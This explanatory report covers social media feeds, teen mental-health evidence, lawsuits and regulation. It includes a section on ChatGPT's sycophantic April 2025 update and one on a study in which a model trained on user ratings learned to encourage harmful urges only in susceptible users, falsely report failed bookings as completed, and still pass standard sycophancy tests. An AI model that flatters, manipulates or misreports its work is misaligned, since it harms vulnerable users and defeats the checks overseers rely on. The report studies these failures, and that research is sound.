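The largest deactivation experiments have found small benefits, mostly in adults. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 elections. Their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations. During the 2020 election, a second project with more than 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users compared those who left for six weeks with those who left for one. The six-week group did better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Instagram improvement would move a person from the 50th percentile to just under the 52nd.

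Allcott and colleagues found that the benefit of leaving Instagram seemed to come mostly from women under 25. This finding is less certain because it comes from an exploratory analysis. It fits the concern about teenage girls, but the experiment included no one under 18.

Christopher Ferguson (2024) combined 27 experiments on social media use and found an average effect of 0.088 standard deviations, not distinguishable from zero. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch replied that the review mixed studies lasting several weeks with others so short that participants may still have been missing their phones. They found clearer benefits from cutting back in the longer studies.

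A person who quits Instagram may miss messages and parties because their friends still use it. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri et al., 2022) avoids this problem by studying the gradual arrival of Facebook at American colleges between 2004 and 2006. After Facebook arrived, an index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations, and the researchers suggest that students compared themselves unfavourably with others. Facebook didn't introduce its News Feed until September 2006, when this expansion was over, so engagement ranking can't explain much of the effect. A network of profiles and photographs may be able to make students unhappy without any recommender.

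Surveys of teenagers cover far more people but are weaker evidence about causes. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed data on 355,358 adolescents in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019). Digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. Their measure of technology use included television and games as well as social media. Jean Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same kind of data for social media alone and found associations of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 among girls. Even the larger figure leaves more than 95% of the variation unexplained, and some of the association may exist because unhappy girls spend more time online.

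These studies compare different amounts of use, including none, rather than a ranked Instagram with an unranked one. Stray and colleagues changed how feeds were ranked and found no significant effect on well-being, but they tested adults on other platforms and did not aim to reduce posts about bodies or self-harm. Only Meta could easily run such a test on teenagers' feeds, and it would need to take great care over their consent and safety.

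### One plaintiff and the average teenager

A small average effect can coexist with serious harm to some people. Suppose that, out of 1,000 teenagers, giving up Instagram would improve the mental health of 40 by a full standard deviation and make no difference to the other 960. The average improvement would be 0.04 standard deviations, almost exactly what the Instagram experiment found. Those 40 families would have good reason to be angry, even though a researcher would describe the average effect as tiny. But the average would be the same if all 1,000 teenagers improved by 0.04 standard deviations, and then nobody would have much of a case. We can't determine from the average alone which scenario is closer to the truth.

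In 2019 Justin Cheng and other Meta researchers surveyed 20,000 American Facebook users and estimated that up to 3.1% had what they called problematic use, meaning that they felt unable to control it and that it harmed their sleep, work or relationships. That is a small minority, but at that rate up to 3.1 million of every 100 million users would be affected.

The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether negligence was a "substantial factor" in harming one woman, Kaley. It did not have to find that social media was the only cause, or even the main one. American University (2026) points out that this undermines the defence that teenage mental health is complicated, because a complicated illness can have several substantial causes. Jurors heard about Kaley's life in far more detail than any survey would record, but they still had to infer how she would have fared without Instagram from experts,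 documents and her own account.

So Orben and Przybylski could be right about the average adolescent and the jury right about Kaley. We can't infer from her verdict how many other teenagers have been harmed in the same way, or from R.K.C.'s withdrawn claim that there are few. A regulator setting rules for all teenagers needs to know how many are badly affected, how many benefit from the apps, and whether changing the feed would help the first group without greatly reducing the benefits to the second.

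### What the courts and companies called it

The juries found negligence, failure to warn and unfair trade practices. The states alleged deception, harmful design and violations of a children's privacy law. Lawyers and reporters spoke of addiction and compared the companies to tobacco firms. Meta presented the settlement as a way to support teenagers and help parents. In an open letter quoted by Platformer, it urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures. YouTube defended itself partly by denying that it was social media.

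None of these legal claims depended on whether a feed uses AI. Endless scrolling would raise the same questions if a person chose the posts. Yet Meta calls the Facebook feed an "AI system" in its public explanations of how it ranks posts, and in July 2026 the European Commission named personalised recommendations among the addictive features in its preliminary findings against Meta.

AI appears in the settlement mainly as part of the remedy. Meta already uses it to detect children who lie about their age, and must now build and test a model to find users under 13. The agreement's definition of a new competitor to Facebook and Instagram excludes apps that are mainly AI chatbots. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that the deal put AI developers "on notice" to prepare protections for children now. She meant companies that might be sued next, as some chatbot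 makers already have been, rather than the engineers who rank posts on Instagram.

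## ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that caused ChatGPT to flatter its users. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or the users' interests. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and afterwards treated the episode as a matter of safety. Yet part of the probable cause was a training signal that scored answers higher when users liked them, much like the signals that feeds use.

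### What OpenAI changed

The update changed GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains such updates. OpenAI first shows the model examples of good answers. It then has the model answer prompts, scores the answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

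The April update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI had reason to expect this to help, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed ChatGPT's memory, which lets it draw on earlier conversations, and added newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

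A simplified, invented example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this together. A man tells ChatGPT that he called his neighbour a parasite for cycling to work, and asks whether he was right. One possible answer advises him to apologise, and the other praises him for speaking his mind. The thumbs signal and a second change both favour agreement, each with a weight of 0.6.

| What the score includes | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
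|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Main signal and thumbs | 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.10 | 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.94 |
| Main signal, thumbs and second change | 1.10 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.40 | 0.94 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.48 |

Training still favours the honest answer if only one of the changes is made, but it favours the flattering answer if both are. An engineer who tested the changes one at a time would have seen no problem.

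### Why the tests looked good

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of skills such as maths, coding and conversation produced generally good results. None of the tests in its launch process tracked sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm caused by malicious users, whereas a model can also flatter users who have no bad intentions.

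OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. This was weak reassurance, because the company judged such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which measure the same approval the model had been trained to win. A platform that both trains and tests its feed on engagement has the same problem.

Expert testers, who spent time talking to the model, came closest to finding the fault. Some told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI chose to trust the users' ratings over the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

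OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday OpenAI reduced much of the effect by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives along with a user's messages. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first, shorter account of the update.

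OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to treat behavioural faults, including deception, invented facts and personality problems, as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B tests looked good and the only evidence against the model was testers' impressions. Facebook had applied nearly the opposite rule to its feed in 2020, when, according to Anna Stepanov, a material fall in the engagement metric was enough to block a fix.

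### Thumbs and clicks

A thumbs-up is a more deliberate signal than the passive ones feeds mostly rely on. But people can sincerely approve of something that is bad for them or for others, such as the attacks on political opponents that remained in Milli and colleagues' simulated feed.

Both signals also arrive quickly. The man in the example rates ChatGPT's answer before he speaks to his neighbour again. OpenAI concluded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, a Google paper, that current methods of training chatbots rest on the same mistake, the assumption that what people prefer in the moment will be good for them over time. But a chatbot rewarded for months of satisfaction, like a recommender that optimises for the long term,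 might earn the most reward by making its users easier to satisfy.

In both cases, users' reactions help train the next version. With a feed, those reactions also influence what people post, and the feed can only choose from what they have written. If nobody has posted praise for insulting cyclists, it can't show the man any. ChatGPT can write that praise for him on the spot, using details he has just supplied. OpenAI is therefore more plainly responsible for the words than Facebook is for a stranger's post. OpenAI can also train its model to write a better answer, while a feed can only move a bad post down.

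Outsiders can detect a chatbot's flattery more easily than a feed's bias, because anyone can ask several models the same question and compare the answers. The person being flattered is in a worse position to notice. If a model flattered only certain people, researchers asking standard questions might miss it too.

### A model that learns whom to manipulate

Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown how this could happen. Two of the researchers, Micah Carroll and Anca Dragan, had earlier proposed the penalty for recommenders that change people's tastes. For this paper, the team trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

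The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already undergone safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. In each round, the researchers trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, then collected new ones. In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rated it highly if it encouraged them. In another, they asked it to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without their knowledge. Within a few rounds, the model had learned to encourage drug use and to falsely tell users that failed bookings had gone through.

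Not everyone rewards bad advice, so the researchers also tried a version of the therapy setting in which only 2% of users did. The model learned to recognise these users from background details, such as signs that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It encouraged their harmful urges and gave everyone else sound advice. This strategy earns the highest possible score, since both groups get what they reward. It would also do well in an A/B test, because 98% of users would be as satisfied as before and the other 2% would be happier.

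On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original. The remedies the researchers tried worked only partly. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the model's test scores but changed its behaviour little. When they had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

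The main limitation is that Williams and colleagues programmed their simulated users to reward harmful answers, and they admit that some of this feedback was unrealistic. They showed what training on approval can produce if such users exist, but there is no evidence that GPT-4o singled out vulnerable people. Unlike Russell's argument about recommenders, their result does not depend on long-term planning. The conversations lasted only one or two turns. When they tried to reward the model over as many as ten turns, training became unstable and the harm did not increase significantly.

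### What flattery does to people's judgement

Experiments with people have found that sycophancy affects how they see their own quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Some of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. When the forum had decided that the poster had, the models still took the poster's side 51% of the time.

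The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical chatbot. Those who got the flattering one rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of being in the right, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make other amends. In all three of the study's experiments, people also trusted the flattering answers more and were more inclined to use the model again. The study measured people's intentions and did not check whether they later apologised.

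Warning people about sycophancy may not help much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) warned some of their 2,610 participants that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning made them trust the chatbot less, but did not reliably reduce the chatbot's effect on their view of the conflict.

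Most of these experiments consist of a single conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people, most of whom talked to a chatbot every other day. Those with a flattering chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those with a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they did not spend less time with other people. In a separate test, 54.6% of 500 people chose the flattering chatbot over a neutral one and one that challenged them, mostly because it made them feel understood.

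The best evidence on the other side comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people choices, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, and asked which way they were leaning. Some then talked to an ordinary chatbot, which offered 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Those with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had decided alone, though they should have moved apart if sycophancy pushes people further in the direction they already favour. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3% of whom had predicted that the chatbot would move people apart.

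These results conflict less than they seem to, because Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a more critical one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot with none. A flattering chatbot with useful information may be better than no chatbot and worse than an honest one. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment supports this reading. Its more sycophantic chatbot brought people's choices together less than the other version did, but did not push them apart. The subject probably matters too, because a chatbot can supply facts about investment that outweigh its flattery but has only the user's account of a family argument.

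The studies differ more on companies' incentives. Cheng and colleagues fear that firms will keep sycophancy because it brings people back. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people considered the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, so flattery may already be near the level that users like best. That would remove the commercial reason to increase it but wouldn't give companies a reason to reduce it.

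Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening questions to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these were about as sycophantic as the ordinary model in their experiment, with no upward trend over time. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, was less sycophantic than GPT-4o. Flattery therefore remains common, though it is usually milder than in April 2025.

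### Emotional reliance and the lawsuits

In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. OpenAI uses the term for signs that someone is becoming attached to ChatGPT at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show possible signs of heightened attachment. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 0.15% of them would be 750,000 people. OpenAI warns that such rare conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates may change significantly.

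OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* reports that the share of acceptable answers on a test of difficult conversations rose from 50.7% for the August version of GPT-5 to 97.6% for the October version. OpenAI wrote the test and the policy behind it, and another language model graded the answers. The test measures whether ChatGPT's answers follow that policy, so it can't show whether people became less attached to ChatGPT.

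On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) calls sycophancy a "design feature" and argues that ChatGPT's memory draws people "further and further into engagement". It describes the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports that the complaint also uses OpenAI's own account of the April update against the company. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reported that dozens of states demanded documents from OpenAI the same month and were examining ChatGPT's agreeable tone, among other features.

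On 14 October eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI separately. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable so that people would trust it and use it for longer. Like the states that sued Meta, they rely on consumer protection law. But some of their demands go much further, and would restrict work on self-improving AI unless OpenAI can show that it is aligned with human values. The states evidently see no need to separate a chatbot's excessive agreeableness from the larger dangers that the catastrophic sense of AI safety covers.

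OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and that it wants rules for the whole industry (quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that OpenAI also said teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information or practical tasks. We can learn little from an average about the small group who may have become dependent. The complaints cover dangerous medical advice and help with planning violence as well as flattery, so even a verdict against OpenAI might not show that training on approval was to blame.

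### Whether a feed trained on clicks fails in the same way

OpenAI wrote of trying to "realign the model's behavior". The April update fits the usual idea of an alignment failure because the model did something its developers had not intended. This does not necessarily mean that a feed trained on clicks is misaligned too.

There is a good case for the inference. Both systems optimise for a proxy, the user's reaction, and both find ways to get it without benefiting the user. If anything, a click is a poorer guide to that benefit than a thumbs-up. It also doesn't seem to matter that a feed selects content while a chatbot writes it, since a chatbot that answered only with flattering passages from other people's books would still be sycophantic. Williams and colleagues point out that recommenders already learn from repeated rounds of real users' reactions, and expect similar commercial pressures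 to shape how companies train chatbots.

The inference from ChatGPT to feeds is weakest on what the developers wanted. The ChatGPT update violated the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A feed that wins clicks for a company that wants clicks violates no such description. Facebook's 2018 formula is a much better match because it also failed to do what the company said it wanted. Judged by the developer's intentions, the inference therefore holds for that formula but not for every feed trained on clicks. Under the wider standard of social judiciousness, one has to show that the feed does harm, and its resemblance to ChatGPT doesn't show this.

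The states' lawsuits raise the same difficulty for ChatGPT. If OpenAI made it agreeable on purpose to keep people talking, as the states allege, then the model did what its developer wanted, and flattery was a business decision, like designing an endless feed. This is hard to believe of the April update, because OpenAI quickly withdrew it, but easier to believe of the milder flattery that remains in many companies' models.

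Another objection is that a language model can carry bad habits from one task to another. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned in one setting often appeared in others. A ranking formula that favours angry replies will not develop other harmful behaviour as a result. People who worry about more capable AI therefore have a reason to study sycophancy that they do not have for studying feeds. But a fault can be a failure of alignment even if it does not spread to other tasks.

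*Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) avoids the argument about intentions. It treats chatbots and engagement-driven recommenders as one class of safety problem because both can gradually harm people through their emotions, and it holds that even "otherwise aligned" systems can cause such harm. This category is broad enough to include much ordinary advertising. But it fits what OpenAI did after April 2025, when the company began testing for emotional reliance without first deciding whether the model or the business was at fault. A social media company could likewise let its testers' unease block a ranking change that had done well in A/B tests, whether or not anyone called the old ranking misaligned.

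## Meta's two sets of safety rules and the laws behind them

Meta has rules that let two senior executives hold back an AI model because of the harm it might do, but these rules do not cover the ranking of posts on Facebook and Instagram. The company runs some of the world's largest feeds and trains advanced general-purpose models. It checks the models for catastrophic risks under a frontier safety framework, and deals with the feeds through content rules, product reviews and the reports it has to file in Europe. European and American laws separate feeds from advanced models in much the same way.

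### Which models the framework covers

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2026, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system. Meta tests how much a new model could contribute to disasters in these three areas and rates the risk as "critical", "high", or "moderate or lower". It may release a high-risk model only after safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides, and Meta publishes a report on the tests.

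If a new model is likely to be more capable in the three areas than those Meta has already tried on users, Meta must make a preliminary assessment even before an A/B test. For a feed, the A/B test is often the main check on a new ranking.

The framework applies only to "Frontier AI", which Meta defines as a new or substantially modified, highly capable, general-purpose generative model that it is developing for deployment. The model must also either be likely to match or exceed certain earlier models in the three risk areas, or have taken at least 10²⁶ calculations to train.

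A ranking model does not meet this definition. It predicts likes and replies but can't write a recipe or answer a question, and training it with more than 10²⁶ calculations would not make it general-purpose. The distinction could become less clear, because companies have begun to build recommenders from language models, as YouTube has with Gemini. If Meta built a feed on one of its frontier models, the framework would cover that model. Meta would then test it for risks involving weapons, hacking and loss of control, but would not have to test how its rankings affected users.

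### Four tests for a catastrophic risk

The definition alone excludes feeds, but Meta also explains which harms it considers. A risk must pass four tests, and the table applies them to two harms people attribute to feeds.

| Test | What Meta requires | Mass violence, as in Myanmar | Gradual harm to teenagers' mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path to the outcome, with at least one scenario that can be simulated | Probably passes | Probably passes |
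| Catastrophic | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects | Passes | Disputed |
| Net new | An outcome that existing tools could not produce without general-purpose AI | Fails | Fails |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Effects that people feel at once, or that no feasible measure could prevent | Passes | Mostly fails |

A harm can be plausible without being proven, so the lack of a causal estimate for Myanmar would not rule that case out. Researchers could simulate a false rumour that draws angry comments and spreads until a crowd gathers. Whether the harm to teenagers is catastrophic depends on whether one looks at the small average effect or the total number seriously harmed.

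The "net new" test is the clearest obstacle. People spread hatred on Facebook in 2017 without any general-purpose AI, so the harm was not new in Meta's sense, however many died as a result. The test makes sense for deciding whether to release a model, because Meta needs to know what the model would add, but it would be a strange way to rank dangers by importance.

Meta has changed the wording of this test. The earlier Frontier AI Framework (Meta, 2025) used all existing tools and resources as the baseline, so a danger might have stopped counting as new once a rival's chatbot offered the same help. The baseline is now a world without general-purpose AI, which closes that loophole for chatbots but makes no difference to feeds.

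A massacre would pass the last test because its effects are immediate. Distress and political hostility would usually fail it, because they build over months and Meta can change its ranking in the meantime. But a company that has a remedy might not use it. Facebook limited its fix for viral falsehoods in 2020, and that harm would still have failed Meta's test because Facebook could have remedied it at any time.

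Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms may "unfold gradually or be partially remediable". It says these harms remain serious but assigns them to "other safety and integrity processes" outside the framework.

It also covers some gradual harms. Its cyber risks include fraud on a vast scale, such as scams in which criminals spend a long time winning a victim's trust, where losses across many victims add up to a catastrophic total. If many separate financial losses can add up in this way, it is hard to see why many separate injuries to health could not. Meta is also studying how people might slowly lose the ability to oversee AI as they come to depend on it, although it considers the methods for testing this too immature to include yet. Both dangers involve general-purpose AI, so feeds seem to be excluded more because of the kind of technology they use than because their harms are gradual.

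The 2026 version also lowered the bar for how much a model must contribute to a disaster. Meta used to ask whether a model would "uniquely enable" the disaster, and now mainly asks whether it would "substantially contribute", meaning it would be a material factor. This is close to the "substantial factor" standard that the Los Angeles jury applied to Instagram. A feed could hardly have met the old standard, since hatred has many causes, but it could meet the new one. At the same time, Meta changed the consequence of a critical rating from "stop development" to "develop with mitigations".

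### The other safety and integrity processes

Meta's Community Standards describe what people may not post on Facebook and Instagram. The company also publishes rules on what it will not recommend and what it will show to fewer people, such as clickbait. These rules affect ranking, but they mostly apply to individual posts, and they do not limit how many points the ranking formula may give for an angry comment.

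Until 2023 Meta also had a central Responsible AI team. That November, The Information reported that the company had split it up, sending most of its members to work on generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said the team's members would continue to support responsible AI across the company. Feeds may have lost less than the split suggests because, according to Karen Hao's 2021 report in MIT Technology Review, the team concentrated on bias in algorithms and Facebook's leaders gave it little room to work on misinformation and polarisation.

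The framework also mentions a mandatory risk review for new launches across the company. In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of privacy and social risks. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complex ones, but the documents suggested that it was also considering automating reviews of integrity and risks to young people.

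It is unclear how such a system would classify a change like Facebook's in 2018. Giving comments more weight adds no feature and collects no new data, so it might look like routine maintenance.

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) reports that the company tested Muse Spark, the model behind its chatbot, both for the severe risks in the framework and against its long-standing policies on violence, child safety and crime. There is no equivalent report on each new version of the feed. The closest documents are the yearly risk assessments that Meta files in the EU for Facebook and Instagram.

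The European Commission, the EU's executive, thinks those assessments are inadequate. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (July 2026) said that Meta had not considered features such as highly personalised recommendations and endless scrolling, and had disregarded information about how long minors spend on the apps at night. The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and endless scrolling by default and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". Meta can still contest these preliminary findings. The Commission is separately investigating whether Meta's recommenders draw users into "rabbit holes", where they see more and more of the same harmful material.

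### Two European laws with one term

The Commission is relying on the Digital Services Act (DSA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Union, 2022). The DSA requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, and before they launch any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include serious harm to mental health and damage to elections and public debate. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that platforms must consider how the design of their recommenders contributes to these risks, and then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce them.

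CMPF, a media research centre in Florence, notes that the EU's AI Act of 2024 defines systemic risk, while the DSA does not. The AI Act defines it as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant impact on the EU market or society. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has such capabilities. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

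An ordinary ranking model falls outside these duties for the same reason it falls outside Meta's framework. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a platform that builds a general-purpose model into its service and manages the model's risks under the DSA will generally satisfy the AI Act too, unless the model creates significant risks that the DSA does not cover. The AI Act also bans some manipulative techniques in any AI system, but the ban applies only if, among other conditions, the technique distorts people's behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. That would be hard to show for an ordinary feed.

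Feeds almost faced stricter rules under another part of the AI Act, its list of "high-risk" uses, which includes AI that sorts job applicants. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add the recommenders of very large social media platforms to that list. Platforms would have had to keep technical records, arrange human oversight, manage risks throughout the system's life and show that the system met the requirements before putting it into service. Negotiators for the Parliament and the EU's governments dropped the item from the final law. They met in private, so their reasons are uncertain, but the most likely one is overlap with the DSA.

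The final list does include AI intended to influence election outcomes or how people vote. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment suggests that a feed can change political opinions, but that would not put X's ranking on the list, because a system built to raise engagement is not intended to influence voters.

### Fifty casualties from one incident

California's 2025 law on frontier AI has a much narrower definition of harm. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. The law defines a frontier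 model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same figure Meta uses.

Suppose that posts about cyclists made drivers so hostile that they deliberately injured 60 cyclists over a year, each in a separate attack. No single incident would reach the threshold, even if a court could trace every attack to the feed. If one post led a mob to injure 60 people in an afternoon, the incident would meet the casualty threshold, but the feed would still not be a frontier model and would have done none of the things on the list.

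The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs and around 30 governments support, is also limited to general-purpose AI, though it covers a broad range of harms. Its 2026 edition discusses effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions, both of which can develop gradually. Its scope would include a companion chatbot that gradually makes someone dependent, but not a feed that does the same.

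### The case against TikTok

The Commission's case against TikTok, opened in February 2024, is the most direct attempt so far to use the DSA against engagement ranking. In February 2026 the Commission announced its first findings of the year, which concerned endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It said TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how often people opened the app, and that users could easily dismiss its screen-time tools. TikTok called this "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). A second set of findings, in July, concerned minors' accounts.

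The third set, on 6 November, concerned the ranking itself. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports Commission officials as saying that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged the engagement-based recommender of a major platform. The officials deliberately studied videos that were neither illegal nor against TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day", because these become harmful only through repetition. They examined about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and concluded that TikTok's protections don't work, since refreshing the feed helps only briefly and the "not interested" button stops having an effect after a while. The Commission has kept its testing methods secret so that platforms cannot game them, which also means that outside researchers cannot check them.

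In its 2025 risk report, TikTok acknowledged that repeatedly watching permitted videos on some subjects could harm people's well-being. Its main remedy is "dispersion", software that avoids showing too many similar videos in a row. Isola points out that TikTok does not disclose in the report how much repetition it allows. TikTok rated the risk as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them, but these ratings covered a broad category that also included dangerous challenges and comparing oneself with others. It supported the lower rating partly with figures on videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide and self-harm. Those figures can't show whether dispersion works, because dispersion applies to videos that TikTok leaves up.

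TikTok may have had better evidence. According to an internal review reported by Bloomberg and cited by Martin, the company kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. A 16-year-old in that group died by suicide in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Comparing the control group with other users could show whether the changes reduced exposure, though one death cannot show whether they would have helped. Isola finds this kind of comparison missing, and Liberties and EPD, two European campaign groups, make the same complaint about platforms' risk reports in general.

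The Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to what users explicitly say they want, according to *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026). Stated preferences are probably a better proxy than viewing time, but they are still imperfect, since a teenager with an eating disorder might explicitly ask for diet videos. The Commission has also proposed a law, the KIDS Act, that would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. The word "solely" could make this rule weak, because large platforms already mix in surveys and other signals.

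None of the findings against TikTok is final. The company called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate", and it can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. The maximum fine is 6% of global annual turnover. Stokel-Walker reports that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion.

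Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), a legal commentary on the similar case against Meta, argues that such a fine would be unlikely to survive in court. It supports action on addictive design, but argues that companies must be able to tell in advance what the law requires. The DSA does not mention endless scrolling, autoplay or engagement optimisation, and the Commission has not used its power to issue guidelines on addictive design. The commentary suggests that the findings are mainly meant to pressure companies to negotiate. Dittmer's *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (2026), which describes the design of such feeds as inherently toxic, also calls for clear binding rules. Broad duties let regulators respond to harms that legislators did not foresee, but they also let platforms argue for years about what they have to do.

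### Whether feeds need separate rules

There are good reasons to test feeds and frontier models differently. Meta can check whether a new model would help someone make a biological weapon before anyone outside the company uses it. If a ranking formula harms people, it probably does so over months, so a test before launch would miss much of the harm. Meta can also change a feed's ranking within days, but it cannot get back every copy of a model once it has published the weights, the numbers that make the model work. It therefore makes sense to be strictest with models before release and to monitor feeds closely after launch. A single framework for every serious harm might also leave the people who test for weapons risks with less time for that work.

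If strictness is measured by fines, the strictest rules do cover slow harm on a large scale, at least in the three laws discussed here, although critics object that such harm falls outside them.

| Law | Applies to feeds? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Yes, on very large platforms | 6% of global annual turnover |
| AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Not to ordinary ranking models | 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
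| California's frontier AI law | No | $1 million per violation |

For Meta, 6% of its 2025 revenue would be about $12 billion, roughly the guaranteed part of its $17 billion settlement with American states.

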